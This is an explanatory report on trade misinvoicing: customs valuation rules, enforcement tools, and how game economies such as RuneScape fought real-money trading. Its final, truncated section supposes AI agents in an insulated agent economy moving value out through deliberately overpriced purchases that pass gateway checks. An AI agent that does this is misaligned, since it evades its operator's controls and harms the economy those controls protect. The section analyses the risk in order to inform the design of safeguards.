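Buehn and Eichler compared 86 countries' records of their trade with the United States between 1980 and 2005, treating the American figures as correct. They had data on the premium only until 1998, and their regressions for that period cover 44 to 51 countries. When the premium was 10 percentage points higher, over-invoicing of imports was about 5 points higher as a share of the goods' true value. Over-invoicing of exports was about 5 points lower, as their theory predicts.

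These effects are suspiciously large. Over-invoicing of exports averaged only about 10 percent in the data, but the estimates imply that a 50 percent premium would reduce it by more than twice that amount. A few countries with extreme premiums may account for much of the result. Buehn and Eichler also classify a country as over- or under-invoicing by the sign of its gap, after allowing 10 percent for freight and insurance. If the true cost was 5 percent, a country that recorded its imports accurately would appear to under-invoice them by about 4.5 percent.

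Their other results support duties more than profit taxes as a motive for misinvoicing. Countries that collected more import tax had more under-invoicing of imports and less over-invoicing, while income taxes had little effect. An increase in fines equal to 0.1 percent of GDP was associated with a fall of about 1.7 percentage points in under-invoicing of imports. But this measure includes fines of every kind, not just customs penalties, so it may reflect how well a government enforces its laws in general.

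Patnaik and colleagues measured capital controls with an index of legal restrictions that runs from −2.54 for the most closed countries to 2.54 for the most open. Their data cover 53 countries' trade with industrialised countries from 1980 to 2005, but their main regressions include only 16 to 36 countries. Each one-point increase in openness went with a fall in under-invoiced exports of about 0.9 to 1.4 percent of total exports. They attribute an effect of this size to a tenth of a point in their text, but the coefficients they report are for a full point. Moving from one end of the index to the other would correspond to a fall in under-invoicing of 4 to 7 percent of exports.

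The effect appeared only in developing countries. Patnaik and colleagues advise caution about the cause, because governments that open their capital accounts often improve their institutions and economic policies at the same time. Exporters may keep less money abroad because the law has changed, or because they have more confidence in the country.

For imports, duties mattered more than capital controls. Each additional percentage point of duty reduced over-invoicing by about 0.3 percent of imports. Patnaik and colleagues suggest that over-invoicing to move money out and under-invoicing to save duty partly cancel out in the import figures. They also found slightly more over-invoicing of imports when a country's currency was overvalued. Overvaluation often leads to a parallel premium, so this finding gives some support to Buehn and Eichler's result.

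Patnaik and colleagues' estimates of the amounts are much less reliable. They calculate that misinvoicing moved capital equal to 7.6 percent of GDP in developing countries and 1.8 percent in industrialised ones. The highest national figures were 67 percent in Hong Kong, 46 percent in Singapore, 39 percent in Belgium and 30 percent in South Africa. The first three handle large amounts of other countries' goods, and South Africa classified its gold exports differently from its partners. These totals look more like the result of legitimate differences in trade records than a measure of capital flight.

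Kellenberg and Levinson also looked for an effect of capital controls and found no significant one. They had no direct measure of controls, so they used inflation instead, reasoning that the two tend to go together. This was a weak test because inflation has many other causes.

Trends in China provide some indirect evidence. After allowing for taxes and the type of exporter, Ferrantino and colleagues found that US recorded imports fell by about 20 percent relative to China's recorded exports between 2002 and 2007, which narrowed the gap between the two countries' records. Investors increasingly expected the Chinese currency to rise during this period, which gave exporters a reason to bring money in instead of keeping it abroad. Farhad and colleagues found that the kinds of misreporting that move money out of China declined as the government relaxed its controls on outflows. But China also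 joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and had to make its trade system more transparent, so better records could explain part of both trends.

### Why the evidence on duties is stronger

Most of the good evidence concerns taxes on trade. Studies of world trade, Chinese exports and individual containers all find that traders declare less when a higher declaration would cost them more. The evidence on misinvoicing to move capital comes mainly from comparisons between countries, and the two main studies disagree about which type of misinvoicing responds. These results support Nitsch's conclusion that we don't know how much capital flight drives misinvoicing.

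Part of the difference lies in what researchers can test. Duties vary by product, so economists can compare a taxed product with an untaxed one in the same port and year. Capital controls usually apply to all products, so economists have to compare different countries or years, which also differ in many other ways.

Trade records also reveal duty evasion more readily than evasion of capital controls. An importer can understate a price without the supplier's help, and the supplier's honest export declaration then exposes the difference. Moving money abroad often involves a cooperative supplier, and if both declare the same false price, the records show no gap. The weaker statistical link with capital controls is therefore not good evidence that traders seldom use false invoices to evade them.

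## What can customs check, and what happens when it does?

Because importers declare less when duties are higher, customs officers have good reason to doubt some invoices. But they can't replace a price just because it looks suspicious. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to charge duty on the price the importer actually pays, so customs normally has to accept a genuinely low price even when it reduces revenue.

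### When customs may reject a price

One of the WTO agreement's conditions for using the invoice price is that the price must not depend on some other consideration that customs cannot value. This could rule out the invoice prices in the earlier example of two machines bought from one supplier, one overpriced and the other underpriced by the same amount, if customs learned that the two prices were linked.

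Customs can also reject a price because it doubts the documents. Under the WTO's *Decision Regarding Cases Where Customs Administrations Have Reasons to Doubt the Truth*, an official first asks the importer for an explanation and more evidence. If reasonable doubt remains, the official must tell the importer why and allow time for a reply. Customs must then give its final decision, with reasons, in writing. The importer can appeal to a court, and can collect the goods in the meantime by providing a guarantee for the duty.

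Customs may doubt a value that does not reflect what the goods are worth, even if it has not questioned the invoice or the proof of payment. Guidance from Belgium's finance ministry, FPS Finance, cites a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice for this rule.

After rejecting a price, customs must try these substitutes in order:

1. the price of identical goods from the same country, sold to the same importing country at about the same time;
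2. the price of similar goods, on the same terms;
3. the resale price in the importing country, minus the usual profit and expenses, local transport, duties and taxes;
4. the cost of production plus the usual profit;
5. a value that customs reaches by other reasonable means, using data available in the importing country.

The importer can ask customs to reverse the order of the third and fourth.

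Suppose a wholesaler declares $20 fans at $12. If other importers recently paid $19, $20 and $22 for the same model, customs must use the lowest price, $19. If nobody has imported comparable fans, customs turns to the resale price. If the fans sell for $29, customs would deduct $6 for profit and expenses, $1 for transport and $2 for duty, leaving a customs value of $20.

The rules work less well against over-invoiced imports. The importer who declares a $1.0 million machine at $1.3 million has paid $1.3 million and can prove it. Customs would have to show that part of the payment was not for the machine, and if it succeeded, the importer would owe less duty.

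Customs has five main ways to find a price worth challenging:

| | Misinvoicing it can reveal |
|---|---|
| **Reference-price list** | Under-invoiced imports; over-invoicing only if the list also sets a maximum |
| **Inspection before shipment** | Under- and over-invoiced imports, including false quantities and descriptions |
| **Matching bank payments** | Any of the four types, if the payment differs from the declared price |
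| **Exchanging data with other countries** | Any of the four types, if the two customs declarations differ |
| **Audit after clearance** | Any of the four types, if the company's books or later sales reveal the true price |

### Reference-price lists

A reference-price list gives officials a standard value to compare with each invoice. According to *Customs Valuation in Developing Countries and the World Trade Organization Valuation Rules*, many countries relied on such lists to clear goods easily without endangering revenue, and to protect domestic producers. Exporters complained that customs raised declared values without justification. If customs charges duty on the listed price whenever the invoice is lower, an importer that truthfully declares a discounted price pays duty on money it never spent.

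The WTO agreement forbids customs to use minimum values as the basis for duty. Officials can still use a list of such values to decide which invoices to question, and the two uses are not always easy to distinguish. In a Greek case that the tax news site VATupdate summarises, the documents were vague and officials could not physically inspect the goods. The EU's Court of Justice accepted the use of "lowest acceptable prices" from EU-wide statistics under certain conditions, provided the importer had a chance to justify a lower price.

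Lists go out of date, as Pakistan's official value for solar panels did. They also show dishonest importers the lowest price they can safely declare. If the list gives $18 for all fans, an importer of $40 fans can declare $18 without attracting attention.

Officials may also abuse the discretion that a list gives them. *WTO accession and tariff evasion*, by Javorcik and Narciso, studies 15 countries that joined the WTO between 1996 and 2008. Before these countries joined, their officials could value imports using reference prices or their own judgement, and importers under-reported prices more when tariffs were higher. That relationship disappeared once customs had to accept invoice prices. Javorcik and Narciso argue that this happened because officials could no longer offer a low valuation in return for a bribe.

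The countries probably made other reforms when they joined, which could have had the same effect. Ecuador helps separate the two explanations because it joined the WTO but delayed the valuation rules for five years. The two economists explain in VoxEU that the link between tariffs and under-reported prices persisted there during the delay and disappeared afterwards.

Importers seem to have changed how they evaded duties. After the countries joined, under-reporting of quantities rose with the tariff. Importers also appear to have declared more goods as similar products with lower duties.

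### Inspection before shipment

Some governments hire private firms to inspect imports before they leave the exporting country. The inspectors check the quantity, value and tariff classification, usually at the exporter's premises or the port, and report to the importing government. Inspection costs money and may delay honest traders. The importing country's customs officers still collect the duty and can ignore the report.

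*Using Internal and External Sources of Information to Reduce Customs Evasion* compares trade records and finds that such inspections seem to improve enforcement. It also finds less evasion in products that a country imports often, perhaps because officers learn what those products cost. But the benefit can disappear if importers can avoid inspection.

Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, studied a case of this in the Philippines. From November 1989 to February 1992, the government required inspection only for goods from nine Asian countries and territories, including Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Shipments with a declared value below $5,000 were exempt, so importers split large consignments or understated their value. The government cut the threshold to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November, without warning. Yang used imports from the rest of the world as a comparison group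 because the cuts did not affect them.

Goods going to export processing zones were also exempt from inspection. Licensed manufacturers there could import materials duty-free, and local informants told Yang that some of the goods ended up on the domestic market. The table shows each route's share of imports by value before and after the change.

| | Nine inspected countries | All other countries |
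|---|---|---|
| **Shipments of $500 to $5,000** | 5.1% → 3.7% | 1.9% → 1.9% |
| **Shipments under $500** | 0.3% → 0.3% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| **Shipments to export processing zones** | 4.9% → 9.1% | 5.2% → 5.7% |

The raw figures suggest that the reform shifted 3.7 percent of the inspected countries' imports to the zones. Yang's main estimate, which weights countries and products by their trade before the reform, is 2.7 percent. With the same weighting, the share of imports arriving in shipments of $500 to $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points. The combined share of all three routes rose by about 1 point, but the margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 1.5 points to a rise of 3.5. Yang therefore could not rule out that total duty avoidance had stayed the same.

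Yang explains the shift by the costs of each method. Splitting shipments is easy to start but requires extra packaging and paperwork every time. Using a zone requires a licence or a partner who has one, after which each shipment is cheap. In a simple version of the model, an importer chooses the method and the smuggled share of its goods, *s*, that give the highest profit:

**profit = duty at stake × s − c × s² − F**

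Here *c* is the running cost and *F* is the fixed cost. Suppose splitting shipments has a running cost of $100,000 and no fixed cost, while using a zone has a running cost of $50,000 and a fixed cost of $20,000. A stricter inspection rule then doubles the running cost of splitting to $200,000.

| Duty at stake | Before the stricter rule | After the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| **$60,000** | Splits shipments and smuggles 30% | Splits shipments and smuggles 15% |
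| **$80,000** | Splits shipments and smuggles 40% | Uses a zone and smuggles 80% |

The rule works on the smaller importer but leads the larger one to smuggle twice as much.

The Philippine data fit this model, because the shift to the zones was larger for products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes. This suggests importers wanted to avoid duty, not just inspection delays. Some may have avoided it legally, since a manufacturer that moved its factory into a zone no longer owed duty on its materials.

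Yang estimates that the lower threshold cost the government a net $36.8 million by February 1992. The government gained $21.9 million in duty on small shipments, but lost $33.3 million on goods that went to the zones and spent $28.0 million on additional inspections. The inspection firm charged at least $225 per shipment, or 45 percent of the value of a $500 shipment, while the average tariff was 17.8 percent. On these figures, the government would have lost about $5 million even if nobody had switched to the zones.

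### Matching declarations to bank payments

Comparing bank payments with customs declarations exposes traders who declare one price but pay or receive another, such as an exporter who overstates a sale to collect a subsidy.

Even legitimate payments often don't match individual declarations, because importers pay deposits and instalments, return faulty goods, or settle several shipments with one transfer. They then have to explain the difference, and a bank that holds payments until the records match could delay their trade.

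The check fails when the payment follows the false invoice, as with the $1.3 million machine, or when the importer pays the hidden part in cash or through hawala. The amounts can also match when the trade is fake. In June 2026, Moroccan customs and tax authorities uncovered a network of seven companies that had faked commercial transactions to justify sending money to foreign partner companies. *Maroc : la douane démasque une fraude massive* (2026) puts the damage at 1.17 billion dirhams, or about $117 million, including tax evasion and false declarations. Tax inspectors turned to the banks to investigate.

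### Exchanging data between countries

Customs can ask the exporting country what value the supplier declared. This would expose an importer's false price if the supplier declared the true one. It would also expose re-invoicing through a third country if customs knows where the goods came from. For exports, customs can ask the importing country what the buyer declared, which could reveal under-invoicing if the buyer gave the real price. These checks cause honest traders little delay, though they may worry about competitors learning their prices.

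The WTO agreement bars customs from disclosing confidential information unless whoever supplied it consents or a court needs it. Under the WTO decision on doubtful values, it is appropriate for members to help one another "on mutually agreed terms", but they are not obliged to. The exporting country usually loses no revenue when an importer elsewhere evades duty, so it has little reason to spend staff time on requests for help. Even prompt cooperation will not expose a false price if the exporter declared the same one.

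### Audits after clearance

An audit after clearance lets the goods leave the port without delay. Auditors can later compare the invoice with contracts, accounts, bank records and resale prices, so they are more likely than a port official to find an over-invoiced import. But honest companies have to keep records and spend time answering questions. They may also receive a bill for extra duty long after they have sold the goods, when it is too late to raise the price.

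The main weakness is that the importer may have disappeared by then or, like the solar panel companies in Pakistan, may have existed only on paper. A guarantee taken at the border would protect the duty, but customs would have to doubt the value before releasing the goods.

### Ranking declarations by risk

Customs can examine only a small share of shipments closely, so some administrations use machine learning to choose which ones to inspect. *GraphFC* (2023) describes a model that uses data such as the importer's identity and the product code to predict how likely each declaration is to be fraudulent and how much revenue an inspection would raise. The model learns partly from the results of past inspections.

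Those results are a poor guide to fraud in general. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues, 2025) points out that known frauds are rare and that many more may be hidden among the declarations nobody inspected. Court decisions can also take so long that traders have changed their methods by the time a case is settled. *GraphFC* counts only undervaluation as fraud, so a model trained this way would not learn to give an over-invoiced machine a high score.

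Other programs look for unusual declarations without needing examples of known fraud. Bin Ramli (2025) applied several such methods to 100,000 trade records in *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*. The methods flagged 1,351 unusual prices and selected 1,288 shipments for priority review, but these were warnings rather than confirmed frauds.

In October 2026, Whitehead's *Morocco’s Customs AI Audits $65m in Imports, Recovers $5m in Undervaluation* reported that Moroccan customs had used AI and other risk-analysis software to audit imports worth nearly 650 million dirhams. Hespress' *الجمارك تستعين بالذكاء الاصطناعي لضبط عمليات مشبوهة بـ650 مليون درهم* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, explains that the software picked out invoices whose prices differed from reference values in the goods' country of origin. Investigators then examined the documents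 and used information from foreign customs authorities. They recovered nearly 50 million dirhams, including duty, fines and collection costs.

That is about 8 percent of the value of the audited imports. Measuring how much the software contributed would require comparing these imports with shipments that officials had chosen by other means.

A month later, Hespress' *الذكاء الاصطناعي يتيح للجمارك المغربية استرجاع 73 مليارا من مستوردين* (2026) reported that customs had recovered 730 million dirhams from dozens of importers. This is more than the total value of the imports in the October report, so either the two figures cover different audits or one is wrong. The sources for the November report stressed that a price difference was not final proof of fraud.

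*Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence, from Madagascar, on how inspectors respond to warnings. It examines a service that told inspectors what each item in certain high-risk declarations should cost. This advice made inspectors 21.7 percentage points more likely to report fraud and raised tax collection by 5.2 percentage points, but it slowed clearance. Importers had declared values averaging 37 percent below the advised ones. Correcting a value 37 percent too low would raise it by 59 percent, so inspectors recovered only a small part of the likely loss.

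Chalendard and colleagues also ran a randomised trial from October 2018 to February 2019, in which the customs risk unit gave inspectors more detailed comments on some high-risk declarations. Where inspectors had no valuation advice, the comments increased reports of fraud by 3.1 percentage points and tax collection by 1 point. Only comments with specific information, such as prices or earlier transactions, made a significant difference. Telling inspectors that someone would review their work led them to scan more shipments, but they did not find more fraud or collect more tax.

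Both kinds of information had less effect on revenue when the potential tax loss was large, which Chalendard and colleagues attribute to corruption. Any ranking system trained on inspectors' decisions is also vulnerable, because if inspectors let a large importer's false declarations pass, the system will treat those declarations as honest.

### Testing the digits

Statistical tests can also look for invented numbers in a trader's whole record. In many large collections of values, the first digit is 1 about 30 percent of the time and 9 less than 5 percent of the time, a pattern known as Benford's law. The expected share of values that begin with digit *d* is:

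**share = log₁₀((d + 1) ÷ d)**

Honestly declared customs values tend to follow this pattern when a trader has many transactions in many products. As a rule of thumb, Barabesi and colleagues suggest at least one product for every five transactions. Someone who makes up values may use the digits too evenly. The test affects honest traders only if it leads to an audit.

A trader who knows Benford's law can choose first digits that fit it, so Barabesi and colleagues developed tests that also use the later digits. For a value of $3,472, for example, they write 3.472 and examine the 0.472. Under Benford's law, these remainders average about 0.468. Remainders spread evenly between 0 and 1 would average 0.5, which is slightly too high to fit the law.

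Barabesi and colleagues applied the new tests to two traders whom investigators in an EU country already considered suspicious. Both traders passed the usual first-digit test. For the first, one of the new tests gave a result that would occur less than once in 10,000 times under Benford's law. The second trader's results on two of the tests were also unlikely, at about 2 in 1,000, but it had only about one product for every 20 transactions, so the law may not have applied to it. The researchers caution that lawful business reasons could explain such results.

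Digit tests would also miss an importer who under-invoices by declaring exactly 70 percent of every true price, because values that follow Benford's law still follow it when they are all multiplied by the same number. The tests might catch an importer who invents each figure separately.

### Goods and services without a market price

The checks work best on goods that many traders buy and sell. *Differentiated Products and Evasion of Import Tariffs* compares standardised goods with differentiated ones, which vary in quality and features. For each extra percentage point of tariff, the gap in trade records grew by 0.4 percent for standardised goods and 1.7 percent for differentiated ones. Importers under-reported quantities of both, but misstated prices only for differentiated goods.

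Customs has few ways to replace the declared price of a machine built to order. No identical machine exists, and perhaps no similar one. The importer uses the machine instead of reselling it, so there is no resale price. The production cost is in the foreign manufacturer's accounts, which the WTO agreement forbids customs to demand. Customs can examine them only if the manufacturer agrees and its government does not object. Otherwise, customs must estimate the value by "reasonable means", using whatever data it has at home.

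Intellectual property makes it easier to divide a price. Suppose the supplier invoices the $1.0 million machine at $0.7 million and charges a separate $0.3 million licence fee for the software that runs it. If the importer had to buy the licence to get the machine, customs should add the fee to the dutiable value. Customs should also add the value of design work that the importer supplies free to the manufacturer, if the work was done abroad. But customs must base any addition on "objective and quantifiable data", and an importer can hide the second contract.

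Customs may never see a service sold on its own. An importer that wants to move $0.3 million out of the country can pay that sum for advice from a foreign consultant, who secretly passes the money back to an account abroad. There is no shipment to weigh and no second customs record to compare. A bank or tax inspector may ask for the contract and a copy of the advice, but the consultant can supply a genuine report, and an outsider would struggle to show that it was worth only $10,000.

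## Have closed digital economies leaked in the same way?

Many online games have their own currency, which players earn by fighting monsters, gathering materials and making things to sell. Most operators forbid players to sell it for real money. But operators have to let players trade with one another, because few players can produce everything they use. This puts operators in much the same position as a government with capital controls, which has to let importers pay for goods.

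Selling game money for real money is called real-money trading, and producing it for sale is called gold farming. Heeks (2010) estimated in *Understanding "Gold Farming" and Real-Money Trading* that about 400,000 people worked as gold farmers, perhaps 85 percent of them in China, and that the trade was worth more than $1 billion. Heeks described the data as uneven and cited another estimate ten times as high.

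In a typical sale of game gold, the customer pays on a website, and the seller's character then meets the customer's character in the game and hands over the gold for nothing, so the operator sees only a gift. The sale resembles an under-invoiced export, with the real payment made out of the authorities' sight.

The gold stays in the game, however, and the dollars stay outside it, just as each payment in hawala stays on its own side of the border. The rule that separates the two economies still fails.

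### RuneScape's trade limits

RuneScape is an online fantasy game run by Jagex, a British company. Until late 2007, its players could give one another as much gold as they liked. A year later, Andrew Gower, one of the founders, explained in Jagex's *Wilderness and Real-World Trading Q&A* that this had to end because gold selling, credit card fraud and the use of bots (programs that play automatically) were all growing rapidly. Many sellers paid for their subscriptions with stolen cards, so Jagex lost money on them. According to the player-written RuneScape Wiki, banks had threatened to stop processing the company's payments.

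Jagex announced the limits in *Trade and Drop Changes* on 10 December 2007. A trade counted as balanced if the official values of the two sides were within 3,000 gold pieces (gp) of each other, and no player could gain or lose more than that in 15 minutes. The rule applied immediately to certain accounts, mostly new ones, because sellers kept replacing banned accounts. Everyone else received only warnings until the first week of January 2008.

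When the full ban took effect, Jagex's *Unbalanced Trade Removal* gave experienced subscribers more freedom. Their limit depended on Quest Points, which players earn by completing quests. For players with 50 to 200 points, the published table follows this formula:

**limit = 3,000 + 180 × (Quest Points − 50)**

A player with 100 points could gain or lose 12,000 gp every 15 minutes, and one with 200 or more could gain or lose 30,000 gp. The lower of the two players' limits applied to any trade, so a seller using a new account was always limited to 3,000 gp. At that rate, delivering a million gp would take about 83 hours. According to Heeks, a million gp sold for $10 in 2005 and $4.50 by late 2009.

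Jagex also closed less obvious routes. It capped the stakes in duels, because a player could transfer wealth by losing on purpose, and hid valuable dropped items from other players. It ended open combat in the Wilderness, an area where the winner of a fight could take the loser's possessions.

The official values came from the Grand Exchange, the game's central market. Jagex's *The Grand Exchange* explains that players could generally trade there only within 5 percent of a "market price", which changed in response to trades on the Exchange. Jagex had to set starting prices for more than 15,000 items, and admitted in *Future Changes to Recent Updates* that some were wrong.

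### One trade at two prices

Players who disagreed with an official price soon got round it by adding "junk" to a trade to make up the difference, a practice described in RSBandB Informer's *Junk Trading and the Economy* (2010), an article on a player-run site. Junk meant items such as unfinished bows, willow logs and cheap seeds, which few people wanted at their official prices.

Suppose a rare party hat has an official price of 100 million gp, but players will pay 128 million. The seller also has 100,000 unfinished bows, officially priced at 300 gp each but really worth about 20. The buyer offers 130 million gp for the hat and the bows together.

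| | Official value | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer gives coins** | 130 million | 130 million |
| **Seller gives hat** | 100 million | 128 million |
| **Seller gives bows** | 30 million | 2 million |
| **Difference between the two sides** | 0 | 0 |

Without the junk bows, the software would have blocked an honest sale at 128 million, because the official difference would have been 28 million. The error in the price of the bows cancelled the opposite error in the price of the hat. An importer who buys one overpriced machine and one underpriced machine from the same supplier offsets the errors in the same way.

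The bows could also disguise a gift. If a gold seller gave a customer 30 million gp for the bows alone, the trade would still look balanced, but the customer would gain 28 million gp, worth $126 at the late-2009 rate.

Jagex nevertheless said that junk trading did not allow real-money trading, and the difficulty of getting the junk helps explain why. A customer with no bows would have to pay about 30 million gp for them on the Exchange, which would cancel the gain. Buying them from another player for 2 million would itself be an unbalanced trade. The customer could make 100,000 bows by hand, but someone who pays to avoid work in a game is unlikely to do that. The loophole was more useful to experienced players who already had a large stock of junk.

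The game designer Koster, in *Digging more into RMT*, argues that no software can reliably separate fair trades from lopsided ones. It would have to impose a fixed value on every item, but players trade because they value things differently. In the game Ultima Online, a tub of black dye was officially worth about one gold piece but sold for hundreds of dollars on eBay. Players can also sell services, such as healing another character in a fight, without a trade that the software could detect. Koster concludes that only ending all interaction between players would end real-money trading.

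One of Koster's readers replied that operators only need to make the business unprofitable, since customers want quick delivery and will not take part in elaborate schemes. RuneScape's history mostly supports this view.

### The effect on sellers and honest players

Gower reported that real-money trading was "MASSIVELY reduced" and that bots and card fraud were at some of the lowest levels Jagex had seen. The company was judging its own policy, but it could measure card fraud directly from the payments it had to refund.

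Black-market prices are harder to interpret. If the limits had cut the supply of gold while demand stayed the same, its price should have risen. Heeks found that RuneScape gold did not lose value against the dollar between October 2007 and June 2008, though it did later. Slow and risky delivery would also have driven customers away, so prices could have stayed low even if sales had collapsed.

Some sellers stopped delivering gold. According to the RuneScape Wiki, most asked customers for their passwords and earned the gold on the customers' accounts. A limit on trades could not stop this because no trade took place.

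Honest players could no longer give friends large presents or lend them valuable equipment in the old way. RSBandB Informer's *The Destruction of the Game…The Bad points* gives the example of two players who agree on 250 gp each for 75 lobsters. If the official price had been 200 gp each, the total difference would have been 3,750 gp, and a player with the basic limit could not have completed the sale.

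Players protested in the game, and the RuneScape Wiki says thousands reportedly quit. In a February 2008 statement reproduced in RuneHQ's *The State of Play* (2008), Jagex conceded that it had fallen "some way short" of making every player happy. The trade publication MCV reported that Jagex had closed 60,000 accounts for breaking the rules and that the game was understood to be growing again. Jagex later relaxed the limits, setting the highest at 60,000 gp every 15 minutes, according to Mod Mark's *Trade margin increase*.

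### The return of free trade

In December 2010, Jagex asked players whether to restore free trade and Wilderness combat. The RuneScape Wiki records 1,234,658 votes, 91 percent of them in favour. Because one question covered both changes, the result does not show how many players objected to the trade limits.

Free trade returned on 1 February 2011. Jagex's *The Wilderness and Free Trade Return!* turned the official price into a non-binding "guide price" that could move by up to 5 percent a day. Lead designer Mark Ogilvie told Massively (2011) that Jagex could now find bots more efficiently, act faster against accounts holding gold for sale, and confiscate the gold. The company had moved from blocking suspicious trades to investigating them afterwards, much as a customs service might replace checks at the port with audits after clearance.

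Sellers went back to delivering gold in person. Jagex later brought back a limit for new free accounts only. Under its *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures*, these accounts could give away no more than 25,000 coins' worth a day but could receive gifts of any size. This restricted the disposable accounts that sellers could use for deliveries without affecting established players.

In 2013, Jagex introduced an official alternative called Bonds. A player can buy a Bond from Jagex with real money and sell it for gold to another player, who can use it to pay for a subscription. MCV's *Jagex chokes RuneScape gold farmers with Bonds system* reported soon afterwards that the wealth generated by gold farming had fallen by more than 80 percent.

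The black market survived, however. Hogan-Hennessy, Xenopoulos and Silva (2022), in *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy*, studied Old School RuneScape, a separate version of the game, in 2021 and 2022. A million gp cost an average of $4.17 through Bonds but about $0.50 from illicit sellers, the opposite of a parallel premium. Because anyone could buy gold officially, illicit sellers had to offer a discount of almost 90 percent to compensate buyers for the risk of fraud or a ban.

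In December 2021, Jagex began taking 1 percent of most sales on the Exchange, where gold farmers sell much of what they gather. Illicit prices did not change noticeably, and Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues infer that the tax had little effect on real-money trading. The test was weak because 1 percent of $0.50 is only half a cent, which would be hard to detect when sellers' prices ranged from $0.45 to $0.58. They also had no data on how much gold the sellers sold.

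### Finding sellers by whom they trade with

An operator can avoid having to value items by looking at the pattern of trades. *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 6 million transactions in Lineage, a popular Korean game. One of the researchers worked for NCSOFT, the game's operator.

Lee and colleagues drew a network for each week on one of the game's servers, linking any two characters that had traded. A program divided each network into groups whose members traded mainly with each other. The researchers then sorted the groups by shape and by how their members played, and compared the results with NCSOFT's bans for using bots.

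| Shape of group | Who the members seemed to be | Members banned for using bots |
|---|---|---|
| **One giant group** | Ordinary players | 10.1% |
| **Large stars** | Professional gold sellers | 65.6% |
| **Small stars** | Less organised sellers | 23.0% |
| **Chains** | Traders who buy cheaply and resell | 10.6% |
| **Very small groups** | Ordinary players with one or two trading partners | 7.6% |

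In a star-shaped network, many gold farmers pass what they earn to a few central characters, who store and sell it. The chains formed because Lineage charged a duty on characters that used its shop system more than 40 times in a week, so a trader who reached the limit handed the whole stock to another character. Importers in the Philippines had split their shipments for a similar reason.

Lee and colleagues counted trades from the stars and chains to ordinary players as real-money trades, which made up about 5 percent of the total. The weekly number of these trades correlated at 0.47 with sales listed on two Korean trading websites, while other trades showed no significant correlation. This supports the method but leaves most of the weekly variation unexplained. The evidence against the chains is also weaker, because NCSOFT had banned their members hardly more often than ordinary players.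 Lee and colleagues estimated real-money trading in Lineage at about $60 million a year, a quarter of the game's official sales in 2014.

Gifts can be informative too. *Crime Scene Re-investigation* (2017) mapped trades by people who had broken into other players' accounts and found that they passed on items and money for nothing until these reached a final collector. A series of gifts leading to the same character is harder to explain innocently than a single gift. Jagex used some kind of tracing when it banned 2,300 gold buyers in one week. It insisted in its *Bots and Real-World Trading Update* that none of them had merely borrowed from friends, but did not explain how it knew.

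### Losing on purpose at poker

In online poker, one player can pass money to another by losing on purpose, a practice called chip dumping. Suppose a player bets $500 on a hand with a 20 percent chance of winning, and an accomplice matches the bet. Ignoring the site's fee, the pot is $1,000 and the first player's share is worth $200 on average, so the player has in effect given away $300. Folding after the bet would give away the full $500.

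The operator can calculate this because it knows both players' cards, including those they never reveal. A customs officer cannot value a custom-built machine as exactly. But the calculation cannot show intent, since good players sometimes bluff with weak hands and poor players often misjudge their hands. An operator would have better evidence if one account repeatedly made such losses against the same opponent, or if the two shared a computer or payment card.

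Old School RuneScape had a similar problem with "deathmatching", in which players bet on fights to the death. Jagex decided to ban these bets because of their links to real-money trading. GamesRadar's *After burning down an iconic MMO casino* reports that a first offence would bring a three-day ban and the loss of wealth, while ordinary combat would still be allowed.

### Overpriced goods on a retail platform

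A false price on a retail platform can be public. Suppose a seller lists a worthless e-book at $400, and an accomplice buys ten copies with the proceeds of crime. If the platform keeps 15 percent, the seller receives $3,400 that looks like publishing income. This is over-invoicing without a border, and the order, payment and delivery all match.

The platform could compare the book's price with others, but some honest sellers charge high prices for specialised works. The buyers may be better evidence, since ten new accounts that buy nothing else and share a delivery address or payment card would be suspicious at any price. If the cards are stolen, their owners' complaints may expose the scheme. Until then, the platform earns $600 in commission, so it has less reason to investigate than Jagex had when card fraud was costing it money.

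### How an operator differs from a customs service

A game operator has every transaction in one set of records, so it does not need a trading partner's statistics and has no freight costs or mistaken destinations to explain. It can also change the game's rules. Jagex made dropped items invisible and confiscated gold, while a customs service has to give reasons for rejecting a price and allow an appeal.

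Even so, Jagex did not know what a party hat was worth. It treated its official prices as binding and so blocked honest sales at other prices. WTO rules forbid customs authorities to use minimum values in this way. Jagex had complete records of the in-game side of a trade, but it could not see what a customer had paid a gold seller outside the game.

Network analysis partly makes up for this, but it works best against businesses that serve many customers. A gold seller has to collect from many farmers and deliver to many strangers, which gives the trading network a star shape. An importer who overpays one regular supplier by 5 percent has the same trading pattern as an honest importer.

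## Could AI agents move value out of a closed economy by mispricing?

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks for its owner. Some agents can now bargain and pay. An agent economy is a set of linked digital markets in which such agents trade with one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) also calls it a "sandbox economy" and describes it mainly by its permeability, which is how much events inside it affect the outside economy and vice versa.

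"Virtual Agent Economies" argues that current trends point to a large and highly permeable agent economy that nobody planned. It favors some insulation, such as a separate currency for agents, because automated markets can fail faster than people can react. But it adds that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", since agents have to deal with people and businesses that use ordinary money.

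An insulated agent economy therefore needs at least three kinds of gateway. Agents have to buy outside services such as data, sell their own work to outside customers, and exchange agent currency for ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues want the currency exchange regulated, perhaps with human oversight, so that it does not undo the insulation. Because they are proposing a system rather than describing an existing one, the evidence on whether it would leak has to come from experiments and from more open markets.

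### A purchase of outside data

Suppose an operator gives every user's agent a budget of 1,000 credits and pays approved outside suppliers $1 for each credit an agent spends with them. One agent pays 400 credits for data worth 100. The gateway's software confirms that the supplier is on the approved list, that the agent may buy data, that its budget is sufficient and that a file of the right kind has arrived. The operator then pays the supplier $400.

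As with a false invoice, the value moved is the declared price minus the true price. Here that is 300 credits, which have left the agent economy through an authorised purchase.

The operator's records would look the same if the agent had simply bargained badly. The purchase resembles misinvoicing only if someone set the false price deliberately, for instance because the agent's user secretly owns the supplier. All four types have a counterpart:

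| | Example | Value moved | What the user might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
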